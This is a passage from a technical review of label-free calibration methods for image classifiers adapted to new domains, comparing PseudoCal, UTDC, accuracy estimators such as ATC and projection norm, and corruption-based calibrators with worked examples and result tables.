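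The paper takes the harmonic mean of the share of correctly classified images that keep their label and the share of misclassified images whose label changes. This mean lies between 56% and 63% on nine adapted models, which the paper describes as high, but it could reach 50% even if label changes had nothing to do with correctness. This weakness may not matter much, because a single temperature depends on the whole set, not on identifying individual mistakes.

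### Do matching counts give matching temperatures?

Hu and colleagues argue that two sets with the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions should have similar best temperatures. Matching these numbers doesn't guarantee this, because the best temperature also depends on the logits. For example, if a two-class model is right on 80% of a set and has a logit margin of 4 on every image, the best temperature is $4/\ln(0.8/0.2)=2.89$. With the same accuracy and a margin of 2, it is 1.44.

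*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the paper, stated a stronger condition, that the two sets should have a similar joint distribution of accuracy and uncertainty. This condition is enough with two classes, because the confidence determines the margin. With more classes, the loss on a mistake also depends on the probability the model gave to the true class.

In practice, even the counts don't match. The accuracy on the blends follows from the shares of correctly and wrongly classified images that keep their label:

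| Adaptation method and task | Accuracy on target (%) | Accuracy on blends (%) | Uncorrected ECE (%) | ECE with PseudoCal (%) | ECE with oracle temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD, DSLR to Amazon | 68 | 51 | 16.39 | 4.38 | 2.31 |
| MCD, webcam to Amazon | 67 | 52 | 17.03 | 4.06 | 1.90 |
| BNM, clip art to product | 74 | 58 | 22.09 | 6.31 | 3.14 |
| BNM, product to real-world | 80 | 61 | 15.72 | 4.76 | 1.10 |
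| CDAN, real to clip art | 53 | 41 | 9.83 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| SHOT, ImageNet to sketches | 34 | 31 | 34.71 | 8.42 | 4.39 |
| PADA, art to clip art | 43 | 37 | 20.35 | 2.95 | 2.16 |
| PADA, real-world to art | 63 | 47 | 8.31 | 3.71 | 2.87 |
| DINE, painting to real | 81 | 70 | 12.39 | 5.29 | 1.29 |

In all nine cases, the model is 4 to 19 points less accurate on the blends than on the real images. If the fitted temperatures depended only on accuracy, they would be too high. Yet PseudoCal greatly reduces the calibration error, and for CDAN it nearly matches the oracle.

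The blends probably have smaller margins as well as more mistakes, and the effects of these two differences on the best temperature partly cancel. In the two-class example, the target has an accuracy of 80%, a margin of 4 and a best temperature of 2.89. If accuracy on the blends were 65%, a margin of 4 would give a temperature of 6.5, but a margin of 1.8 would give 2.9. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the effects cancel. Experiments show that they come close to cancelling on many tasks, but this depends on choosing 0.65 as the ratio.

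### Results on adapted models

Averaged over six adaptation methods, the ECE values in percent are:

| Benchmark | No correction | PseudoCal | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 17.05 | 5.20 | 2.21 |
| Office-31 | 11.28 | 5.16 | 2.47 |
| VisDA | 16.15 | 4.46 | 1.06 |
| DomainNet | 12.60 | 2.81 | 1.25 |

PseudoCal removes about 80% of the error that the oracle temperature removes on Office-Home, and about 86% on DomainNet. It also has the lowest average error in this comparison among the methods that don't use target labels. For the CDAN model adapted from photographs to clip art, the ECE is 12.55% with the source temperature, 3.85% with PseudoCal and 3.48% with the oracle temperature.

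PseudoCal also improved calibration for a transformer, and the gain shows in the Brier score as well as ECE. With a Vision Transformer adapted from clip art to sketches using MCC, it lowered ECE from 11.52% to 3.63% and the Brier score from 0.567 to 0.555, close to the oracle's 0.552. Accuracy stays the same, so the better Brier score must come from better probabilities.

On Office-Home, PseudoCal leaves an average ECE of 11.06% for BNM, compared with between 3.5% and 4.4% for the other five adaptation methods. A single temperature could do much better, because the oracle temperature reaches 2.17%.

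One explanation is that BNM moves some misclassified images far from the decision boundary, where blending can't reveal the errors. In the two BNM models that Hu and colleagues analysed, 43% and 46% of misclassified images kept their predicted label after blending. The share was between 23% and 34% in the other models, except DINE. The models also differ in task and accuracy, so this comparison is only suggestive.

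### Results without source data

Hu and colleagues also tested PseudoCal after source-free adaptation with SHOT and DINE.

| Adaptation method | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Uncorrected ECE (%) | ECE with PseudoCal (%) | ECE with oracle temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | DomainNet | 67.25 | 17.88 | 6.00 | 2.33 |
| SHOT | ImageNet-Sketch | 34.29 | 34.71 | 8.42 | 4.39 |
| DINE | DomainNet | 66.36 | 21.81 | 12.20 | 1.55 |
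| DINE | ImageNet-Sketch | 22.27 | 58.85 | 47.76 | 5.90 |

SHOT's result on ImageNet-Sketch is encouraging because PseudoCal removes most of the calibration error even though two-thirds of the pseudo-labels are wrong. DINE's result isn't usable, because the corrected model's accuracy is 22% and its average confidence is about 70% if it is overconfident in every bin.

Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation. On DomainNet, SHOT and DINE differ by less than one point in accuracy, but PseudoCal leaves twice as much calibration error with DINE. This may be partly because DINE uses mixup during adaptation. A network trained on blended images should recognise the main image in a blend more easily. It would then give more blends the same label as their main image, and the fitted temperature would be too low.

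Hu and colleagues analysed blends for nine models, only one of which was a DINE model, and its results fit this explanation. It kept its label after blending more often than any of the others, both on correctly classified images (75%) and on misclassified ones (48%). Training DINE without mixup and applying PseudoCal again would test the explanation.

### Other ways to create mistakes

The same nine models provide an ablation, in which Hu and colleagues replaced the blending step with other ways of altering the images. These are the average ECE values:

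| How the calibration set is made | Average ECE (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.4 |
| Plain pseudo-labels | 37.4 |
| Confident pseudo-labels only | 36.5 |
| Blending features instead of pixels | 25.6 |
| Blending images with the same pseudo-label | 23.7 |
| Strong augmentation from self-supervised learning | 18.4 |
| Blending with random ratios, as in mixup training | 15.8 |
| Random augmentation (RandAugment) | 15.4 |
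| Pasting a patch from another image (CutMix) | 11.1 |
| PseudoCal | 4.6 |
| Oracle temperature | 2.3 |

Calibrating on blends of two images that the model assigns to the same class gives worse results than applying no correction. Such blends rarely cross a decision boundary, so most of them probably count as correct and lower the temperature. The random ratios used in mixup training have a similar drawback, because most are close to 0 or 1 and leave one image almost unchanged. CutMix does better, perhaps because it also adds content from another class.

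Blending features may do badly because blended features still resemble ordinary ones, whereas blended pixels look unlike any real image. If so, PseudoCal relies partly on how image classifiers respond to unnatural inputs, not just on distance to the decision boundary. The cluster assumption alone would not explain why blending pixels works so much better.

PseudoCal also works best with a single temperature. On the same nine models, vector scaling, which gives every class its own factor, leaves an average ECE of 9.1% when fitted on the blends. Matrix scaling leaves 20.1%, which is worse than no correction. A more flexible calibrator can fit peculiarities of the blends and errors in the pseudo-labels that are unrelated to the real target images.

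### Choosing the ratio

The ratio determines how many artificial mistakes there are. For the CDAN model in the table of nine models, accuracy on the blends is 100% at a ratio of 1, where there is no blending, 41% at 0.65, and 23% at 0.51, where both images contribute almost equally. True target accuracy is 53%, so the ratio that would give the same accuracy on the blends lies between 0.65 and 1. It also lies in that range for the other eight models, yet 0.65 works well on most of them.

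Averaged over the nine models, ECE is 14.0% at a mixing ratio of 0.51 and 4.6% at 0.65. Hu and colleagues also tried ratios from 0.51 to 0.9 on Office-Home tasks, and values between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best. Labelling the blended image with a mixture of both images' labels made little difference at ratios above 0.6.

A developer can't tune the ratio for a new target because comparing the results would require target labels. One value did work across benchmarks with 12 to 1,000 classes, but these consist mostly of pictures of recognisable objects, and the same ratio may not suit other kinds of image. For example, a level of blending that preserves the shape of a chair might remove the small details that determine the diagnosis in a medical scan.

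### When it fails

PseudoCal needs a model that has already learned something about the target. Hu and colleagues applied it at several points during the ATDOC run from art to clip art described earlier. At iteration 10, when accuracy was 11.25%, PseudoCal raised ECE from 7.71% to 34.91%. At iteration 50, accuracy was 37.25% and PseudoCal lowered ECE from 11.74% to 6.01%. At iteration 1,000, it lowered ECE from 22.28% to 3.67%.

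They conclude that the method is ineffective below about 15% accuracy. The exact limit is uncertain, because the run has no measurement between 11% and 37%, and an early checkpoint may behave differently from a fully trained model with the same accuracy. DINE, with 22% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, was still badly miscalibrated after correction. A developer without target labels also can't check directly whether the model is accurate enough.

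PseudoCal can also worsen the calibration of a model that is already fairly well calibrated. This happened on three of the 144 combinations of task and adaptation method in the closed-set image experiments, all with an uncorrected ECE below 7%. For example, when ATDOC adapted a model from Amazon product pictures to DSLR photos, accuracy was 91.57% and PseudoCal raised ECE from 4.59% to 6.64%. The blends may have been too hard for such an accurate model, which would make the fitted temperature too high and the corrected model underconfident.

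The method also needs enough target images. Suppose the model has a margin of 1.8 on every blend and is right on 65% of them, so that the correct temperature is 2.9. With 100 blends, accuracy has a standard error of 4.8 points, and an error of that size would move the temperature to 2.2 or 4.3. With 2,000 blends, the range narrows to 2.7 to 3.1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a small batch or a single image may not be enough. UTS has the same weakness. Mozafari and colleagues found that its temperature varied widely with 30 to 50 images but was stable with 500.

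### Later work on calibration without labels

More recent papers have not settled the problem. Penso reports that existing calibration methods for unsupervised domain adaptation often fail when the domains are very different. The ImageNet-Sketch results suggest that the size of the shift isn't the only factor, since PseudoCal worked much better with SHOT than with DINE on the same pair of domains. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* lists calibration without target labels as an open question in object detection, along with whether agreement between different views of an image, or between models, could replace those labels. PseudoCal uses a related signal when it checks whether a prediction stays the same after blending.

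Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, also use soft pseudo-labels, in their case for semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. They noticed that self-training worked much worse with soft pseudo-labels than with hard ones, although in theory the two should be equivalent if the soft ones are perfectly calibrated. They therefore calibrate the model by optimising the soft pseudo-labels. This provides a training signal related to calibration, whereas fitting a temperature to soft labels would only return a temperature of 1.

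Pseudo-labels cause similar trouble in conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible classes instead of a single confidence. The set is supposed to contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that sets sized using pseudo-labelled target data contain the true class less often as the shift grows. The paper proposes mixing hard pseudo-labels with random labels, in a proportion set by a measure of uncertainty. Like the blends in PseudoCal, the random labels introduce disagreements that plain pseudo-labels lack. The sets then contain the true class more often, but they are also larger. In one illustrative experiment, the size of the adjustment also depends on the model's loss on the target data. This loss is taken as known in the experiment, but a developer without labels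 would have to estimate it.

A second model can also supply the missing information. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) corrects a model without labels by using a reference model that is already approximately calibrated, and tests the method on language models answering multiple-choice questions. If the developer has no reason to trust a particular reference, the paper suggests using a small labelled set to choose one. To correct a model adapted to clip art this way, the developer would need another model already well calibrated on clip art, or at least a few labelled clip-art images to find one.

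## Can an estimate of target accuracy replace the missing labels?

A developer can compute the model's confidence on the clip art without labels, so only the model's accuracy is unknown. Several methods estimate accuracy on an unlabelled dataset, and the developer can use the estimate to set the temperature.

### Matching the averages

The simplest approach is to choose the temperature at which the model's mean confidence on the target equals its estimated accuracy. Raising the temperature lowers the confidence on every image, so only one temperature makes the two equal. In the earlier two-class example, where every target image had a margin of 4 and accuracy was 60%, that temperature is 9.9, the same as the oracle temperature.

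An error in the estimate carries over to the confidence. If the developer estimated an accuracy of 65% in that example, the temperature would be much lower, at 6.5 instead of 9.9, but the model would be only 5 points overconfident.

Real images have different margins, so mean confidence can match accuracy when overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others. Suppose that after scaling, the model has 80% confidence and 70% accuracy on half of the images, and 40% confidence and 50% accuracy on the other half. Mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 60%, but the ECE is 10%. A higher temperature would correct the overconfident half but make the other half even more underconfident.

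### Regression on altered source images

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, start from the observation that a classifier usually becomes less accurate as images differ more from its training data. For a classifier trained on photographs, the method works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the labelled validation photographs, for example by rotating them, changing their colours or replacing their backgrounds.
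2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy, using the original labels.
3. Compute the distance between the features of each copy and those of the unaltered photographs.
4. Fit a line that predicts accuracy from distance.
5. Compute the same distance for the clip art and use the line to estimate its accuracy.

The distance is the Fréchet distance, which treats each set of features as a Gaussian distribution. In the version that Penso and Goldberger use for calibration, the covariance matrices are diagonal, so the distance simplifies to

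$$F=\sum_j(\mu_j-\mu'_j)^2+\sum_j(\sigma_j-\sigma'_j)^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ in one set, and $\mu'_j$ and $\sigma'_j$ those in the other. If the fitted line were $0.90-0.01F$, clip art at a distance of 30 would have an estimated accuracy of 60%.

Deng and Zheng found a rank correlation of about −0.91 between distance and accuracy on the altered copies. They then used real datasets to test both the line and a small neural network that also takes the feature means and covariances as input. The accuracies are in percent.

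| Training data | Test data | True accuracy | Estimate from the line | Estimate from the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| MNIST | USPS | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| COCO | Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| COCO | ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The line's accuracy estimates were about 14 points too low on both USPS and Caltech. Caltech images have plain backgrounds, which make them very different from the COCO training images but easy to classify. A single distance doesn't show whether a change makes images harder or easier to classify. The neural network can learn the difference, but it needs many more altered datasets than the line, which works with about 50. Penso and Goldberger use the line with 50 altered datasets.

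The alterations also have to resemble the real shift. Rotating or recolouring a photograph, for example, doesn't turn it into a drawing. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that the method might fail on test data whose patterns the alterations don't approximate.

### Average thresholded confidence

Another approach is to count a prediction as correct if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Deng and Zheng tried this with a fixed threshold of 0.7. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 1.5 points on the natural images, but 18.1 points on the digits.

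*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses source labels to choose the threshold instead. Its method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), scores each image by either the model's confidence or the negative entropy of its prediction. ATC sets the threshold so that the share of source validation images scoring above it equals the model's source accuracy. The share of target images scoring above the same threshold is the estimated target accuracy.

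Suppose a classifier relies partly on the background. In the source data, 80% of the images have a typical background, and the model classifies them all correctly with high confidence. The other 20% have a misleading background, and the model gets half of them right. Source accuracy is therefore 90%, so ATC sets its threshold so that 90% of the source images exceed it. These are all the typical images and half of the misleading ones.

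If 80% of the target images have a misleading background, accuracy falls to $0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.60$. The share of images above the threshold also falls to 60%, so the estimate is right. The images below the threshold don't have to be the misclassified ones, as long as the two groups are the same size. Garg and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple two-class problem with a linear classifier.

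But if the model got only a quarter of the misleading target images right, with the same confidences as before, accuracy would be 40% and the estimate would still be 60%. ATC can detect a fall in accuracy only if confidence falls with it. Garg and colleagues prove that every such estimator depends on some assumption about the shift.

They compared ATC with the model's average confidence after source temperature scaling. Using that average as the accuracy estimate for calibration would be pointless, because matching it would give back the source temperature. The table shows the mean absolute error, in percentage points, for ATC with negative entropy, also after source temperature scaling.

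| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, other digit datasets | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the source and target have the same classes, but the target contains kinds of objects or animals missing from the source. ATC still estimates accuracy much better than average confidence does, but its error of 11 to 18 points is too large for good calibration.

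### Projection norm

Projection norm, from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, retrains a network instead of examining its outputs. It uses the model's predictions on the target as pseudo-labels to fine-tune a copy of the original pretrained network, then fine-tunes a second copy on the same number of labelled source images. The projection norm is the Euclidean distance between the two networks' weights, and a larger distance should mean more errors on the target.

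The idea is that pseudo-labelled target images pass on less of what the original model learned if they have little in common with the source images. Yu and colleagues show that, in a linear model, the test error depends on directions in the target data that are missing from the training data. The model's outputs contain no information about these directions, so no method that uses only outputs can detect them.

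On distorted CIFAR-100 images, projection norm explained 97.2% of the variation in test error, compared with 93.9% for ATC. The difference came mainly from harder datasets. All the methods estimated test error well when it was below 40%, but ATC and average confidence often underestimated larger errors.

But a developer has to convert the distance between weights into an accuracy, using a regression fitted on labelled, shifted data, such as altered source images. The method also needs enough target images for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the regression explained 97.2% of the variation in accuracy with 5,000 images but 46.6% with 100.

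### How UTDC works

Penso and Goldberger use estimated accuracy in Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC). Instead of matching only the averages, they estimate the accuracy in each bin of the adaptive ECE:

1. Measure the adapted model's accuracy on the source validation set, $A_s$, and estimate its accuracy on the target, $\tilde A_t$.
2. Sort the source images by confidence, divide them into $M$ bins of equal size and measure the accuracy $A_{s,m}$ in each.
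3. Multiply every bin's accuracy by the ratio $R=\tilde A_t/A_s$.
4. Sort the target images by confidence and divide them into $M$ bins of equal size.
5. Try a range of temperatures and keep the one at which the confidences in the target bins are closest to the rescaled accuracies.

The last step minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|R\,A_{s,m}-C_{t,m}(T)\bigr|,$$

where $C_{t,m}(T)$ is the mean confidence in target bin $m$ at temperature $T$. The bins have equal sizes, so the rescaled accuracies average exactly $\tilde A_t$. The calculation needs labelled source images, so it doesn't suit source-free adaptation.

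Suppose the source accuracy is 0.90 and the estimated target accuracy is 0.60, so that $R=0.667$. With three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Bin | Source accuracy | Estimated target accuracy | Possible true target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Least confident | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| All images | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

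A source bin's accuracy is at most 1, so an estimated target accuracy is at most $R$. Here the limit is 0.67, even for clip-art images that are as easy to recognise as photographs. If the true accuracies were those in the last column and the model's confidences matched them exactly, the objective would still give a calibration error of 16.4 points. Minimising it could therefore lead to a different temperature from the one that calibrates the model perfectly.

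Penso and Goldberger support using one ratio with a plot of bin accuracies for a single task, from clip art to product pictures. The ratio may well vary more on other tasks, since a shift can leave easy images easy while making difficult ones much harder. The resulting error is limited because the method fits only one temperature. In the example, the top bin pushes the temperature up and the bottom bin pushes it down.

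### UTDC's own results

On the nine Office-Home tasks with CDAN+E, UTDC lowers the average adaptive ECE from 31.3% to 7.9%, compared with 5.2% for the oracle temperature. Because UTDC chooses its temperature using a version of adaptive ECE, the Brier score and NLL also provide useful evidence. UTDC lowers the Brier score from 0.74 to 0.62 and the NLL from 3.40 to 1.95, compared with 0.61 and 1.92 for the oracle.

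The next table gives the average adaptive ECE, in percent, over models adapted with DANN, DANN+E and CDAN+E. It also includes UTDC with the true target accuracy in place of the estimate.

| Benchmark | No correction | Source temperature | UTDC | UTDC with true accuracy | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 28.4 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Office-31 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
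| VisDA | 31.6 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet | 16.7 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

(Two averages printed in the paper don't match the individual results, and the table uses corrected values. For the source temperature on VisDA, the paper prints 34.29%, but the three results average 22.86%. For UTDC with true accuracy and CDAN+E on Office-31, it prints 7.13% instead of 3.79%. Penso repeats both misprints in his thesis.)

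These are large improvements, but Penso and Goldberger go too far in claiming that UTDC beats the baselines on every task. At least one baseline has a lower error than UTDC on 18 of the 66 combinations of task and adaptation method. That comparison is somewhat unfair to UTDC because a developer wouldn't know which baseline to choose, but the source temperature alone has a lower error than UTDC on 12 combinations.

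UTDC also makes calibration worse in six cases. Five involve transfer between webcam and DSLR photos, where the calibration error was already below 3%. The sixth is transfer from product pictures to real-world photographs with DANN, where UTDC raises the error from 15.9% to 18.6%.

### Are the bins worth having?

When UTDC is given the true target accuracy, any remaining gap to the oracle must come from the rescaled bins or the way the temperature is fitted. With CDAN+E on Office-Home, this version's average temperature is 2.56, while ordinary UTDC's is 2.50 and the oracle's is 2.86. Knowing the true accuracy doesn't help at all when the model is adapted from product pictures to real-world photographs. UTDC's temperature there is 1.65 and its adaptive ECE is 10.8%, compared with 2.24 and 2.3% for the oracle.

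In 14 of the 66 cases, UTDC calibrates better with the estimated accuracy than with the true one. This would be unlikely if the rescaled bin accuracies were right, but when they are wrong, an error in the estimate can partly cancel their error.

Simply matching the averages might work as well or better. Suppose the oracle temperature leaves an adaptive ECE of $E$, so that mean confidence at that temperature is within $E$ of the true accuracy. If the accuracy estimate is off by $e$, matching it changes the mean confidence by at most $E+e$. Confidence moves in the same direction on every image, so the bins also change by at most $E+e$ on average. The adaptive ECE after matching is then at most

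$$E+(E+e)=2E+e,$$

ignoring any images that change bins.

On DomainNet, the oracle's error averages 1.3% and the accuracy estimate is off by an average of 3.1 points, so matching the averages would leave an adaptive ECE of at most about 5.7%, compared with 7.2% for UTDC. On the other three benchmarks, this upper limit is higher than UTDC's actual error, so we can't tell from the calculation which approach is better. Penso and Goldberger don't include matching among their baselines, though it would be an easy and informative test.

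### How accurate must the estimate be?

Penso and Goldberger also varied the ratio $R$ on the task from art to clip art. UTDC had its lowest adaptive ECE near the true ratio, where it came close to the oracle, and it beat the baselines over a range of ratios. They conclude that UTDC tolerates errors in the accuracy estimate.

Their comparison of estimators suggests that UTDC tolerates less error in the accuracy estimate. Each cell gives the average error of that estimate in percentage points, followed by UTDC's adaptive ECE in percent.

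| Estimator | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on altered images | 3.3 / 8.7 | 5.0 / 7.8 | 3.1 / 7.2 |
| ATC | 5.1 / 10.1 | 3.5 / 5.7 | 4.3 / 8.0 |
| Projection norm | 6.3 / 11.6 | 6.3 / 10.2 | 5.9 / 8.6 |
| True accuracy | 0 / 6.2 | 0 / 2.3 | 0 / 5.8 |

On all three benchmarks, a better accuracy estimate gives better calibration. Compared with using the true accuracy, each point of estimation error adds about half a point of calibration error on DomainNet and about one point on VisDA. (The estimation errors on Office-31 are 2.8, 3.4 and 4.9 points. The calibration figures printed alongside them don't match the individual task results, so the table leaves them out.)

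Calibration can worsen much more on individual tasks. When DANN adapts a model from clip art to art, adaptive ECE is 15.1% with the estimated accuracy and 3.4% with the true accuracy. UTDC still has a lower average calibration error than the source temperature with all three estimators on these benchmarks. Using an estimate that is off by 6 points is often better than assuming the model is as accurate on the target as on the source.

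### Can the estimators be trusted after adaptation?

The papers that introduced the three estimators tested models trained only on source data. Adaptation can change the quantities the estimators use to infer accuracy.

If alignment makes the source and target feature distributions identical, the Fréchet distance is zero and the regression predicts roughly the source accuracy. The confidences also have the same distribution in both domains, so the same share of images exceeds the ATC threshold. Both estimators would then give a target-to-source accuracy ratio of about 1, however many mistakes the model made on the target images. UTDC would therefore aim for the source accuracy, as ordinary source calibration does.

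Entropy minimisation can cause a different error in ATC's estimate. Suppose 60% of the target images are above the threshold, which matches the true accuracy. If adaptation pushes half of the remaining images over the threshold without changing their predicted classes, the estimate rises to 80% but accuracy stays at 60%. The estimate becomes too high only if confidence rises more on the target than on the source. In a two-class problem, scaling up all the logits in both domains by the same factor would not change the estimate, because the threshold would rise too.

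The regression could also underestimate accuracy on the clip art. It learns from altered photographs, but the network has trained on unlabelled clip art, so the network may be more accurate on clip art than on altered photographs at the same distance.

The average errors in Penso and Goldberger's experiments, 3 to 6 points, are smaller than one might expect from these arguments. Actual models are not perfectly aligned, and some of the biases may cancel. But all three adaptation methods they used are adversarial. BNM and SHOT reward confidence on target images more directly, so they would be a harder test, especially for ATC.

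Projection norm has the largest average error on all four benchmarks, even though it should be less vulnerable to alignment because it starts again from the pretrained network. Converting its distance into an accuracy adds another possible source of error. Yu and colleagues left the method's use in domain adaptation to future work.

A developer could compare several estimators, but agreement is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Yu and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of different estimators on distorted CIFAR-100 images. It was 0.98 between ATC and average confidence, but −0.19 between ATC and projection norm. Two estimators based on confidence will therefore often be wrong in the same cases.

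*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Deep Embedded Validation, a method designed specifically for domain adaptation. It estimates an adapted model's average loss on the target by weighting source validation images according to their adapted features. If the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, this gives an estimate of accuracy, but it depends on the same importance weights that caused problems for weighted calibration.

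A more recent score, PAS, predicts before adaptation how well a pretrained network and a source domain will suit a target. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, report that the score correlates strongly with accuracy after adaptation. A correct ranking of the candidates is enough to choose a source domain, but setting a temperature requires a numerical value for the adapted model's accuracy.

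## Can a calibrator be prepared for shifts it has not seen?

UTDC's regression learns from altered photographs how accuracy falls as images change. Since the labels of these photographs are known, a developer could skip the accuracy estimate and fit the calibrator directly on them. If the alterations cover enough kinds of change, the same calibrator might work on clip art.

### Noise at ten strengths

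Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random noise to the labelled validation images. They choose the strength of the noise by its effect on accuracy:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the clean validation images.
2. Space ten accuracy levels evenly between that value and random guessing.
3. For each level, search for the amount of Gaussian noise that brings the model to that accuracy.
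4. Pool the ten noisy copies and fit the calibrator on all of them, using the original labels.

For a ten-class model with 91% accuracy, the accuracy levels are 91%, 82% and so on down to 10%, with an average of 50.5%. If the model had the same confidence on every image, the fitted temperature would bring that confidence to 50.5%, far too low for clean images. Real networks become less confident on noisy images, so the effect is milder. But the temperature fitted to the noisy images still left about as much calibration error on clean images as no correction.

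Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem. It replaces the temperature with a non-decreasing step function that maps the model's probabilities to calibrated ones. This function is more flexible than a temperature, but it can change the predicted class.

Tomani and colleagues tested the calibrators on changes they had not used for fitting, such as rotation for CIFAR-10 and blur or fog for ImageNet. The networks had trained only on source data. These are the average ECE values, in percent, over four CIFAR-10 networks and seven ImageNet networks:

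| Calibrator | Fitted on | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.3 | 11.3 |
| Temperature scaling | Clean images | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| Temperature scaling | Noisy images | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Isotonic regression | Clean images | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| Isotonic regression | Noisy images | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The noise did not help every network. For VGG19 on ImageNet, it raised the ECE of temperature scaling from 4.5% to 9.3%, worse than the uncorrected network's 5.7%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, the noisy images improved all the calibrators tested with a ResNet-50.

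Tomani and colleagues justify the noise by analogy with the central limit theorem: a complex shift might combine many random changes, whose sum is roughly Gaussian. This is hard to believe for clip art, because noise changes each pixel independently and adds fine texture, whereas a drawing replaces whole regions with flat colour and simplifies the shapes. The ten noise levels cover almost any fall in accuracy, but as with PseudoCal's blends, matching the accuracy doesn't guarantee the right temperature.

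The calibrator also stays the same however large the actual shift is. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, tested the noise method with a spline calibrator, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. The noise lowered a ResNet-152's ECE from 19.6% to 8.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, but raised it from 1.3% to 9.3% on the mildest of three versions of ImageNet-V2.

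### Choosing the corruption by confidence

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use the unlabelled target images to choose the strength of the corruption. Their method, Surrogate Adaptive Calibration (SAC), starts with six copies of the validation set, one clean and five increasingly pixelated. It fits a temperature on each copy, then picks the copy on which the model's mean confidence is closest to its mean confidence on the target images. It applies that copy's temperature to the target images.

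If the six mean confidences were 90%, 84%, 77%, 69%, 60% and 52%, and the model's mean confidence on the target was 70%, SAC would use the fourth temperature. Computing the target mean from random subsets of 100 images worked about as well as using the full set, which is a practical advantage over methods that need thousands of target images.

SAC relies on the assumption that a model equally confident on two sets of images is about equally accurate on them. In one example, Salvador and colleagues distorted ImageNet photographs with an elastic transform, and the pixelated copy with the closest mean confidence also gave the lowest calibration error. On a larger shift, to ImageNet-Sketch, SAC lowered the ECE of an unadapted ResNet-50 to 10.7%, compared with 16.1% for the source temperature.

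A simpler variant, Surrogate Temperature Scaling (STS), fits one temperature on all six copies together and needs no target images. Salvador and colleagues tested both variants on adapted models, using target images held out from adaptation. The Office-Home column averages CDAN's ECE over twelve tasks, and the VisDA column averages ECE over six adaptation methods.

| Method | Office-Home ECE (%) | VisDA ECE (%) |
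|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.0 | 22.8 |
| Source temperature | 13.9 | 23.0 |
| SAC | 14.3 | 17.2 |
| STS | 12.5 | 14.1 |

On Office-Home, SAC was slightly worse than no correction. On four tasks, its ECE was identical to that of the source temperature. SAC had evidently selected the clean copy on these tasks, because the adapted model was about as confident on the target as on clean source images. On one of them, art to clip art, the ECE was still 28.1%.

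Corrupted photographs can't fully imitate this situation, because the adapted model has trained on clip art but not on pixelated photographs. STS avoids SAC's mistake because it doesn't use target confidence, and it beat the source temperature on ten of the twelve Office-Home tasks. On VisDA, however, its results varied greatly with the adaptation method. It reduced ECE from 21.1% to 5.3% for DAN, but only from 23.6% to 22.4% for MCC. MCC discourages uncertain predictions on target images, so the adapted model's confidence on those images may be especially hard to reproduce with altered source images.

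### Combining easy and hard source images

Zou and colleagues change the mix of source images instead of the images themselves. They define a dataset's difficulty as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of correct ones. Their method, Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble (ACE), fits one calibrator on the ordinary validation set and another on a much harder set. The hard set keeps every misclassified validation image but only one correctly classified image for every ten misclassified, so the model's accuracy on it is about 9%. For the ResNet-152 on ImageNet, this reduces 25,000 validation images to 5,885.

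ACE then mixes the two calibrators' logits with a weight that depends on confidence:

$$z_{\text{cal}}=\alpha z_{\text{easy}}+(1-\alpha)z_{\text{hard}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{mean confidence on the target}}{\text{mean confidence on the validation set}}.$$

With temperature scaling, this amounts to a single temperature $T$ given by

$$\frac1T=\frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}}+\frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

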